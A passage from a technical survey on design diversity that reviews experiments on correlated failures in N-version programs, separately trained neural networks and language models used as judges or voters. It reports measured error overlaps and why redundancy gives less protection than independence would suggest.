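Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for the six-language experiment and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, had not tested whether its programs failed independently. They also argued that the UCLA programs had less room to differ. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, while Knight and Leveson's was six pages long and left those choices to the programmers.

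Their answers on quality and isolation are convincing. The students did their own testing in addition to the acceptance test, and the average failure rate of 0.0007 was lower than any the UCLA group had published for its earlier experiments. Some of the students worked 3,000 miles apart, and all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. UCLA had also used students. One participant at Irvine had more than ten years of professional experience, but failures in that person's program still correlated with failures in the program of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

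Joseph also objected that two wrong answers can make a voter choose wrongly only if they match. Knight and Leveson answered that a system without a majority still fails to do its job. This is right for a system that has to keep running. But a press or a vehicle that can stop safely is better off when the wrong answers differ, because the disagreement reveals the error.

Knight and Leveson wanted a controlled experiment and claimed only that independence had failed for one problem. Their result leaves open whether a stricter process would reduce shared faults. Bishop reports a later flight-control experiment, by Lyu and others, that used an improved form of the UCLA rules and much more acceptance testing. After the first acceptance test, seven of the twelve programs had no known faults, and groups of three deciding by majority failed, on average, about 13 times less often than a single program.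 After the second test, eleven of the twelve had no known faults. Strict development and testing seem to reduce shared faults, but they also improve each program, which weakens the case for paying for several.

### The NASA experiment

Knight and Kelly both co-wrote *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), which describes a later, larger experiment. Sixty programmers from four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program that computes acceleration from a set of sensors, leaving out any that have failed. Each version ran on about 900,000 inputs. Knight and Leveson report that the development method was close to UCLA's and that the versions again did not behave independently.

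This result is harder to attribute to the task, because Bishop sees little scope in it for one calculation to hide errors in another. He mainly blames near-identical faults, which arose because programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem. Ten of the twenty versions had no faults, but one fault appeared in five versions. On average, a group of three still failed a quarter as often as a single version. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of groups masked every failure, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less.

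Two quite different faults also caused many joint failures. Both were in the part of the program that selects which sensors to use, so they tended to take effect together, when a sensor failed. One version might then use too many sensors and another too few, and both would compute the wrong acceleration.

### Several versions or one good one

In 1997 Les Hatton argued that three versions are better than one for the same effort, even if they do not fail independently. He compared writing three ordinary programs and combining them by majority vote with spending the same effort on one excellent program. He thought voting would reduce the failure rate more, and that its advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

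Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this argument against the earlier experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average group of three fails 19 times less often than an average single program. If the programs failed independently at the same individual rates, the factor would be over 600. Littlewood and colleagues then removed the worst programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. The factor fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen, which on the whole supports Hatton.

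In the NASA data, by contrast, voting helped least where the versions were already most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues compared six states of the simulated environment, which differed in the sensor failures the experimenters had introduced. In the two states where single versions failed most often, on 2.9% and 0.64% of inputs, voting reduced failures by factors of 12 and 64. In the three where they failed on fewer than one input in 10,000, the factor was between 2 and 5. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve, and that nobody can tell in advance which will happen.

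Neither data set measures the other half of the comparison, which is how much more reliable a single program becomes with three times the effort. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment, by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, that had compared N-version programming with other ways of spending the money. In that experiment, which used eight versions, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. This counts against relying on tests alone to produce one good version, but it also means that extra testing would do little to make several versions independent.

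### Coding agents as programmers

Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them write, run and correct programs. They used 23 models across five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. They asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, once per language, from the original specification and 15 worked examples. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. Twelve of the other 21 did not produce the required program.

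On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. The programs averaged 387 failures each, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). Using different languages did not solve the problem, since there were 419 coincident failures within each language (Python, Rust and Pascal).

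Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle over 90°, but the circumcircle of a long, flat triangle is much bigger. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points do not fit. This mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weak points in the specification, but the circle condition is clear enough, and the error lies in how the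 programs calculate it.

They then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and simulated a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups (68%) never failed. Ron and colleagues regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

The averages overstate the benefit of voting because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of the roughly 18,600 failures by all 48 programs. Voting removes most of an outlier's failures, but simpler measures would too. This program failed on about 1% of cases, so an acceptance test of 1,000 cases would almost certainly have rejected it.

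Voting was much less effective against the circle mistake. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 cases. When a group of three contains at least two of these programs, they outvote any correct program on all 419. Such groups make up 31% of the total (5,406 groups), and their failures alone bring the average over all groups to 131. The worst groups fail 419 times, as often as a typical program with the mistake. Without the outlier, a single program would fail 173 times on average and, on the same pattern, a group would fail about 123 times, so voting would prevent less than a third of failures. Groups of five would be only slightly better, since 27% of them would still contain a majority of programs with the mistake.

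The average describes hardly any actual group, as in the example of the press where one version in ten had the same flaw. Most groups never fail, and nearly all the rest fail 419 times. None of the Codex programs failed, so an engineer who happened to choose one of them would not have needed voting. But the engineer could not have known this before testing the programs against a trusted reference.

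### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, propose a measure of what voting loses through dependence. They call it redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of one program)

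Reliability is the chance of passing every test for a problem. Suppose three programs each fail one test out of 30, so each has a reliability of 0. If they failed independently of one another, a majority vote would pass all 30 tests with a probability of about 0.91. If all three fail the same test, voting doesn't improve reliability and the effectiveness is 0. The ratio of actual to possible gain has no meaning for a set of programs that voting couldn't improve even if they failed independently, so Nogueira and colleagues sum the actual gains and the possible gains over many sets, then divide the first total by the second.

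They applied the measure to 224 programming-contest problems, with twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. After they discarded programs that failed three basic tests, the average reliability of a single program was 0.88. A majority vote raised it to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. The effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so voting achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

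Using different models helped most. The effectiveness was 0.27 for three programs from the same model, compared with 0.44 for programs from at least two models. Mixing languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. The baseline treats all tests as equally hard, as Knight and Leveson's did, so part of the shortfall comes from hard tests rather than from similarity between the programs. However, hard inputs also occur in real use, and voting does not overcome them.

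Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures had the same cause. The programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged in it. Different patterns of failure can therefore give a false impression of diversity.

Their results also bear on Hatton's argument. The best pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the strongest single model, GPT-OSS. They did not test the largest models available, and newer models might give different results. Even so, adding weaker voters to a strong program can make the result less reliable, so engineers should measure the best single program before combining several.

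### Limits of the experiments

All these programs are small. Knight and Leveson's had about 300 to 1,000 lines, while large real-time systems can have millions. They defend this choice by arguing that few projects could afford to duplicate everything, so most would probably duplicate only the most critical functions. Their million cases also represent a long period of use, about twenty years if an unusual event occurred every ten minutes. Nogueira and colleagues add that contest problems should favour independence because the problems are self-contained and have unambiguous specifications.

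The programmers were mostly students or coding agents. Knight and Leveson suggest that students might make more random errors than professionals, in which case professional teams could have more failures in common, but they had no data on this. Unlike human teams, agents may rely on models that learned from much of the same text. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, and they expect a repeat to change the exact counts.

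Most of the figures also describe majority voting, which needs two correct programs out of three, whereas a pair that stops the machine when its programs disagree needs only one correct program. Bishop calculates that if half of all versions are free of faults and the rest share the same faults, a group of three masks all failures with probability 0.5, while such a pair is safe with probability 0.75. However, the pair stops the machine whenever either program is wrong, even when it would have been safe to continue.

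In all of these experiments, every program performed the whole task from the same inputs. None of the experimenters tested a program that only checks another program's answer. Checking an answer can be much simpler than computing it. For example, finding the smallest circle around three points takes some geometry, but confirming that a proposed circle contains them takes only three distance measurements.

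## Experiments with separately trained neural networks

Producing a second version of a neural network takes much less work than producing a second version of an ordinary program, because engineers can run the training procedure again. They can first change the network's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), its training images, its objective or its sensor. Researchers have tried all of these changes and counted how often the resulting networks fail on the same input. Most of the experiments use image classification, in which a network assigns each image to one of a fixed set of categories. Image classification is simpler than steering a vehicle, but its errors are easy to count.

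### Error consistency

Two networks that are each right on 90% of images will both be right on most of them, even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency that allows for this. If the networks have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and fail independently, the share of images on which they are both right or both wrong should be

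c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If the actual share is c_obs, the error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means that the networks share as many errors as chance would produce, a negative value means that they share fewer, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

Suppose engineers test two networks for the factory press on 100 images of hands. Each network misses 10 hands, including 6 that both miss. Both networks are then right on 86 images and wrong on 6, so c_obs is 0.92. Since c_exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, κ is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Independent networks with the same error rate would share one missed hand on average.

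When both networks have the same failure rate *p*, rearranging the formula gives

P(both fail) = p² + κ · p(1 − p)

For small *p*, κ is therefore close to the beta factor, the chance that the second network fails when the first has failed. If each network failed on one demand in 1,000 and κ were 0.56, both would fail on about 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, compared with 10⁻⁶ if their failures were independent.

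The measure only records whether each answer is right or wrong, so it does not show whether two networks give the same wrong answer. It is also noisy, and *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) notes that estimating it can take hundreds of trials per experimental condition.

### A new random start

Training normally begins from random weights. Many different sets of weights give a low loss, so a second run from new random weights usually ends with different weights. But the two networks can still produce nearly the same outputs.

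Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They paired each network with the same ResNet-50, a network of a common design, which classified 76.5% of the photographs correctly. Their main analysis included only networks with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in overlap would not simply reflect differences in accuracy.

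They published each network's accuracy and the share of images that exactly one network of the pair got right. Subtracting that share from the sum of the two error rates and halving the result gives the share that both got wrong. The table shows this calculation for six of the networks.

| Second network | Main change from the first | Second is wrong | Both are wrong | Both wrong, if independent | Error consistency |
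| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Random start | 23.8% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 23.1% | 17.6% | 5.4% | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 25.5% | 17.1% | 6.0% | 0.60 |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture, more training images | 22.1% | 16.6% | 5.2% | 0.65 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 24.4% | 17.6% | 5.7% | 0.65 |
| ALIGN | Objective, training images, architecture | 24.5% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 0.37 |

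The retrained ResNet-50 was wrong on 83% of the images that the first network got wrong. As a safeguard against those errors, it was much closer to a copy than to an independent channel.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk et al., 2021) reports much the same result for far smaller networks. The researchers trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and repeated each experiment ten times. When the two networks differed only in their random start, each misread 8.8% of letters, and their errors had a correlation of 0.71, which equals κ when the error rates are equal. Both networks therefore misread the same letter about 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their errors had been independent. Drawing the starting weights from a different distribution made no difference.

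Some methods produce several networks with less computation than training each one separately, for example by sampling new weights from the region around one trained solution. According to Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, Fort and others showed in 2019 that these networks have different weights but similar predictions.

### A new architecture

A different architecture changes the calculation itself, but it reduced joint errors only slightly. In the table, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 are both wrong on the same 17.6% of images, less than two percentage points below the figure for a new random start. ViT-B/16, a transformer, does a little better. Transformers differ considerably from the convolutional networks in the first two rows, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

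These results all come from pairs that include one particular ResNet-50, but other pairs behave similarly. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs among 66 ImageNet networks of many designs. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if they were independent. The average accuracy was 75.6%, so both networks in an average pair were wrong on about 17% of images, compared with about 6% under independence.

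*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) examined how often a less accurate network, such as a small one that takes little compute to run, could catch the errors of a more accurate one in the same collection of 66 networks. In every pair, the less accurate network was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs on fewer than 5%. These percentages are upper limits on how often the less accurate network could correct the other, because someone still has to work out which of the two is right.

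Separately trained networks also share errors on images unlike their training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, on three kinds of altered image, including 160 that looked like line drawings. On the drawings, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 were the most consistent pair, with a κ of 0.79, despite having 121 and 18 layers. DenseNet-121 classified only 24% of the drawings correctly and ResNet-18 only 20%, and they were mostly right on the same ones. The exact κ is uncertain with 160 images, but in all three experiments the networks were more consistent with each other than people were.

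### New training data

If gaps in the training data cause shared errors, training on different data should reduce them. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this by dividing a set of training images into two halves. The correlation between errors fell from 0.71 to 0.58 on letters, and from 0.73 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. No other change to the data, architecture or starting weights had such a large effect.

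However, the networks also became less accurate. Their error rate rose from 8.8% to about 10.4% on letters, and from 28% to 34% on CIFAR-10. The formula for joint failure, applied to these correlations and error rates, shows that a pair still failed together on about 6.5% of letters, while joint failure on CIFAR-10 rose from about 22% to 26%. A lower correlation is therefore not enough to show that a pair is safer. The reason for the lower accuracy is unclear, since Gottschalk and colleagues report that every network in the comparison trained on only half of the images.

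Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, also divided a training set, the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained two networks of the same design, one on each half, which correctly classified 99.42% and 99.56% of test digits. Adding the two networks' outputs together gave 99.57%, no better than the 99.58% of a single network trained on all the digits. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nixon and others in which groups of networks trained on subsets of the data also did not outperform one network trained on all of it.

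Two random halves of one image collection contain different images but share the collection's gaps and labelling rules. Separately collected data could fill those gaps, but experiments that used it usually changed the training objective too.

### A new objective

Most of the networks described so far learned by predicting the label attached to each image. SimCLR first learns, without labels, to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. Its developers then train it further on the ImageNet labels so that it can classify images. SimCLR and ResNet-50 were both wrong on the same 17.6% of images, so changing the training objective alone helped no more than changing the architecture.

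ALIGN and CLIP learn by matching images to their accompanying text in large collections. They can then classify a photograph by comparing it with category names, without training on ImageNet's labels. Used this way, ALIGN had a joint error rate of 12.5% with ResNet-50, the lowest of any network with 74–78% accuracy. It was still wrong on 53% of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong, more than twice its overall error rate.

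ALIGN differs from ResNet-50 in so many ways that this result does not show which difference matters most. To help separate out the effect of the labels, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested CLIP and ALIGN both without ImageNet labels and with a final layer fitted to those labels. Fitting the final layer raised the error consistency with ResNet-50 from 0.38 to 0.54 for a small CLIP network, from 0.40 to 0.48 for a large one, and from 0.37 to 0.47 for ALIGN. All three also became more accurate, but a larger share of their remaining errors were ones that ResNet-50 also made. Some of this increase may occur simply because the images that a more accurate network gets wrong are harder.

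CLIP tended to do better on images of human-made things, and ResNet-50 on images of nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP's training images came from an independently collected dataset.

### A new sensor

Giving each network different input is the largest change in these experiments. Gottschalk and colleagues simulated this with three-dimensional models of handwritten digits. They rotated each digit to five angles and trained five networks, one per angle, so that each would receive a different view of the same object.

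The average correlation between errors was 0.24, much lower than for the ordinarily trained pairs that received identical images. The individual networks were poor, with error rates between 18% and 30%, but averaging their outputs reduced the error rate to 11%. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, which is still about 30 times the 0.09% expected from multiplying their error rates if they had failed independently.

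For comparison, Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks on identical images of letters. Each network was wrong on about 9% of the images, and all five were wrong on about 4%. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on fewer than one image in 100,000. The networks with different views failed together slightly less often, even though each one was much less accurate. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the value of different views.

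A single network can also process several versions of one image. Doran and Reif took the 11 images of the digit 8 that one of their networks had misclassified and rotated them a degree at a time through a full circle. The network recognised each image at some angle, and ten of them at around 340°, so its errors depended on details of the input. This does not provide a safety check. Doran and Reif knew the right answer, but a system in use would not, and would have to choose between the answers from different angles.

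None of these experiments used physically different sensors. Five views of one computer model all show the same digit, with no rain, glare or dirt. A camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) depend on different physical effects, so their errors might overlap less, but fog or an unusually shaped vehicle could still affect more than one of them. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that their results do not carry over directly to such sensors, and conclude only that nobody should assume independence.

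### Why the same images are hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, some images have a high difficulty for almost every training procedure researchers have tried. One likely reason is that the networks rely on the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classify such images by shape, and the networks mostly by texture. When shape was counted as the right answer, people were right on about 78% of the images and the networks on 12% to 27%.

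On these images, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Its average error consistency with people was only 0.07. CORnet-S had a different structure from ResNet-50, but it was trained on the same images and relied on the same texture cue.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined networks whose training included images with altered textures, which made texture a less useful cue. As the share of decisions based on shape rose from about 21% to 81%, the networks' error consistency with people rose from 0.07 to 0.20. This suggests that an engineer who wants a second network to fail on different images should consider what information it will rely on, not only how many layers it has.

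Some of the measured overlap may come from the test's labels. If a photograph has the wrong label, or shows two objects but has a label for only one, good networks may all give a reasonable answer that the test counts as an error. A safety engineer would need to remove these cases before using the figures to predict joint failures in service.

An attacker can also exploit weaknesses that separately trained networks share. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and others reported that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with a different architecture or different training images. A second network on the same camera is therefore a weak defence against such images, even if the attacker has access only to the first.

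### Training networks to fail differently

Engineers can train networks explicitly to avoid making the same errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two letter-recognising networks together and added a penalty for shared errors to the loss. When one network gave a wrong answer, the penalty increased with the probability that the other assigned to the same answer. A weight controlled how much the penalty counted relative to ordinary accuracy.

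A small weight lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the combined pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. With a very large weight, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%, and many of the new differences between them were new errors.

In the best result with five networks, at least one network was right on 97% of letters, compared with 96% after ordinary training. The penalty did not help the five networks that received different views of a digit. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising the correlation directly, which made it negative but improved the group's performance even less.

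### What ensembles do well

An ensemble is a group of networks whose outputs engineers combine, often by averaging them. It can be more accurate than any of its members. Opitz and Maclin (1999), in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, describe a proof by Krogh and Vedelsby that explains why. When the output is a number and the measure of error is the squared difference from the right answer,

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

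Suppose the right steering angle is 5 degrees and two networks compute 4 and 8. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Each output is 2 degrees from their average of 6, so their variance is 4, and the squared error of the ensemble is 5 − 4 = 1. If both networks instead follow traces of old lane markings and compute the same wrong angle, the variance is 0 and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

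The gains on ImageNet follow this pattern, although the formula does not apply exactly to categories. Averaging the outputs of two ResNet-50s raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.3%. Combining ResNet-50 with ALIGN, which is also right on about 76% of images, raised it to 83.4%. Even a less accurate network can help if its training was different enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues raised one network's accuracy from 82.9% to 86.7% by adding only networks with accuracies of 77.4% or less. But an added network can also be too weak to help. Adding ResNet-50 to their most accurate network lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 89.0%.

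These improvements are averages that include many images one network of the pair already classified correctly. But ResNet-50 and ALIGN were both wrong on 12.5% of images, and for those no rule for choosing between their two answers could have produced a right one. Averaging the networks' outputs occasionally gives the right answer, because a category that both rank second can come first in the combined output, but Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that this happened on only a small share of such images.

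### Disagreement as a warning

A safety system can also compare the two answers instead of averaging them, and stop the machine when they differ. Doran and Reif tested this on 10,000 handwritten digits. One of their convolutional networks misclassified 42. The table shows the results when different networks check its answers. The figures for a copy follow from their finding that the network always gave the same output for the same image.

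| Checking network | Errors it flags | Errors it misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Similar convolutional network, with finer weights | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| Fully connected network, a simpler design | 23 | 19 | 135 |

Flagging 18 or 23 of the 42 errors is useful, but in both cases the two networks agreed on the same wrong digit for the rest. The comparison raises no alarm for these errors, and an operator who saw the agreement might trust the answer more. If the fully connected network's errors had been independent, it would have shared fewer than one of the 42, but it shared at least 19.

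The table also shows a drawback of using a less similar network. The fully connected network flagged five more errors than the second convolutional network but raised 123 more false alarms, mostly because it made more errors itself. On a factory press, each false alarm would stop production unnecessarily.

Networks may also disagree mostly where engineers least need the warning. A classifier normally assigns a probability to every category, and it is unsure when the probabilities are widely spread. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test letters into eight equal groups by how unsure the two networks were. For networks that differed only in their random start, the correlation between errors was 0.45 in the most uncertain group and 0.99 or higher in the five least uncertain groups. Confident errors are rare, so the figures for those five groups depend on few cases. Still, the results suggest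 that networks disagree mainly on images where one network's low confidence could already have served as a warning, and that they tend to make their confident errors together.

Newer and much larger models can also repeat their wrong answers. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models, which are language models that accept images, on a path-following task whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. The experimenters ran each model three times on 300 images because its output was partly random. The average κ between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When both runs were wrong, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, even though many sequences were possible. Comparing two runs would miss all of these identical errors. These results come from resampling the same model, so they don't show how often separately trained models would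 repeat each other's errors.

An engineer who still wants to claim that two networks fail almost independently has to measure κ, the correlation between their failures. Gottschalk and colleagues show that this saves little or no testing compared with testing the pair as a whole. If each network has a small failure rate p, the probability that both fail together is about κp + p². When p is one in 1,000, the pair gets close to the one-in-a-million rate of independent networks only if κ is about 0.001 or less. By the paper's formula, showing with 99% confidence that κ is this low would take about 6.6 million demands, even if the true correlation were exactly zero. Testing the pair as a whole for a one-in-a-million failure rate would take about 4.6 million.

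## Measurements on language models that check language models

Engineers can check a language model's output without training a new network by asking a language model, in ordinary words, whether the output is right. Researchers call the checking model a judge. The judge may be the same model that gave the answer, a related model from the same company, or a competitor's model. How much protection it gives depends on how often it makes the same mistake as the model it is checking.

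### Asking a model to check its own answer

Asking a model to correct any mistakes in its own answer is the arrangement closest to running a copy. The input now includes the first answer, so the second can differ from it. But the weights are the same, so if the model learned something false in training, its review will probably rely on that too.

Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so sometimes makes them less accurate. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarises research in which accuracy fell on every benchmark after such attempts, and research in which models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

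A review can lower accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly. If the review corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers but makes 8 of the 80 right ones wrong, the model ends with 77 correct answers. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct, so its reviews have to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones to avoid lowering accuracy.

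These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The tests also concern reviews done without new information. A person, a software tool or another model can supply feedback that the first model could not have produced.

### Voting among samples from one model

Another approach is to draw several answers from one model and take the most common. Wang and others reported large gains from this method on problems that need several steps of reasoning, where it is known as self-consistency. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), it raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Voting works well there because incorrect samples go wrong at different steps and reach different answers, while the correct ones agree. The same paper cites later work in which the gain shrank as the model's single answers became more accurate.

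Voting helps much less when wrong answers tend to coincide. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 25 samples per question from each of five open-weight models. The table compares the average accuracy of a single sample with that of a majority vote on two sets of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ tests factual knowledge, and the other set comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions.

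| Model | BoolQ, one sample | BoolQ, vote of 25 | HLE, one sample | HLE, vote of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Only one model gained more than three points from voting, and the test sets, with 100 BoolQ questions and 35 from HLE, are too small to measure such differences well. The 95% interval for the largest gainer's accuracy on BoolQ after voting runs from 72% to 88%. But drawing 25 samples takes 25 times as much compute as drawing one, and if the samples had failed independently, voting would have raised a model's accuracy from 74% to about 99%.

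On HLE, all five models were right less than half the time, and voting lowered the accuracy of three of them, as expected from Eckhardt and Lee's result on majorities.

Engineers can make samples more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the extra randomness mostly changes wording.

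They also tried more elaborate voting rules. Weighting votes by each model's stated confidence did not reliably help, because models were often confident when they were wrong. The Surprisingly Popular rule asks each voter to predict how the others will vote, then picks the answer with more votes than predicted. It can find the right answer when a minority knows it and expects most voters to get it wrong. On HLE, doing the opposite of what this rule recommended gave 80% accuracy, so there was no such informed minority. The models were better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging what was true.

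Disagreement between samples is a better warning of error on some tasks than on others, even within mathematics, because how much wrong answers vary depends on the task. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem on two sets of mathematics problems and looked at the problems where the most common answer was wrong. On MATH, a single wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong responses, depending on the model. On AIME, a harder set from a school competition, the share was between 20% and 63%.

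Two wrong answers may be slightly less likely to share the same error if the models are asked to give them in different forms. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write formal specifications, precise logical statements of what a program must do. When two specifications in the same logical language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. For two specifications in different languages, the figures were 21.9% and 5.7%.

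### Combining different models

Engineers can also combine models from several companies, but in practice the gains stop after a few models. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026), twelve models judged whether statements from a medical exam were true, and thirteen did the same for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A rule fitted to past data combined their answers by choosing the verdict that had more often been right when the models gave the same pattern of answers.

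On the medical statements, a group of five models did best, with an error rate of 16.3%. The strongest single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the test runs, so adding four models lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 alone had an error rate of 15.0%, a group of six averaged 14.1%, and all thirteen together averaged 17.1%. Turkmen and colleagues attribute the worse result with thirteen models mainly to their combining rule. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and the researchers had only 8,000 statements from which to learn what each pattern meant.

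Even an ideal rule would stop improving at some point. Turkmen and colleagues describe each model's performance on a question with a hidden score:

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

U measures how easy the question is for all the models, and ξ_j is a separate random term for model *j*. Both follow the standard normal distribution. A model is wrong if its score is below a threshold, which is set so that its overall error rate is ε. The correlation between two models' hidden scores is ρ, which differs from κ, the correlation between their failures.

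As the number of models grows, their individual luck averages out and only U matters. A majority is then wrong on exactly the questions where each model has more than an even chance of being wrong. Their share of all questions is

error with unlimited models = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. On the medical statements, ρ averaged 0.55. If every model had an error rate of 20%, the formula gives a floor of about 13%, however many models vote. On a set of film reviews that the models classified as positive or negative, ρ averaged 0.90, and a 6% error rate could fall only to about 5%.

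Choosing models from different companies lowers ρ. On the medical statements, ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family of models and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. In an example from Turkmen and colleagues, the models judged whether axonal transport, the movement of material along a nerve fibre, runs in both directions, which it does. A group of the strongest models got this wrong because most of the GPT models in it said no. A mixed group with a lower average accuracy got it right.

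The average correlation between pairs of models can still lead to an underestimate of how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested fifteen leading models on 480 questions and found 16 (3.3%) that every model got wrong. A version of the hidden-score formula, fitted to the average correlation between pairs, predicted far fewer. The gap remained when the group included only one model per company. Turkmen and colleagues had found that their formula matched the number of models failing together, but they fitted a separate correlation for every pair and used simpler, true-or-false questions.

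A majority vote can miss the correct answer even when at least one model gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of legal questions, at least one of fifteen models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of the vote's shortfall must come from including weaker models, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

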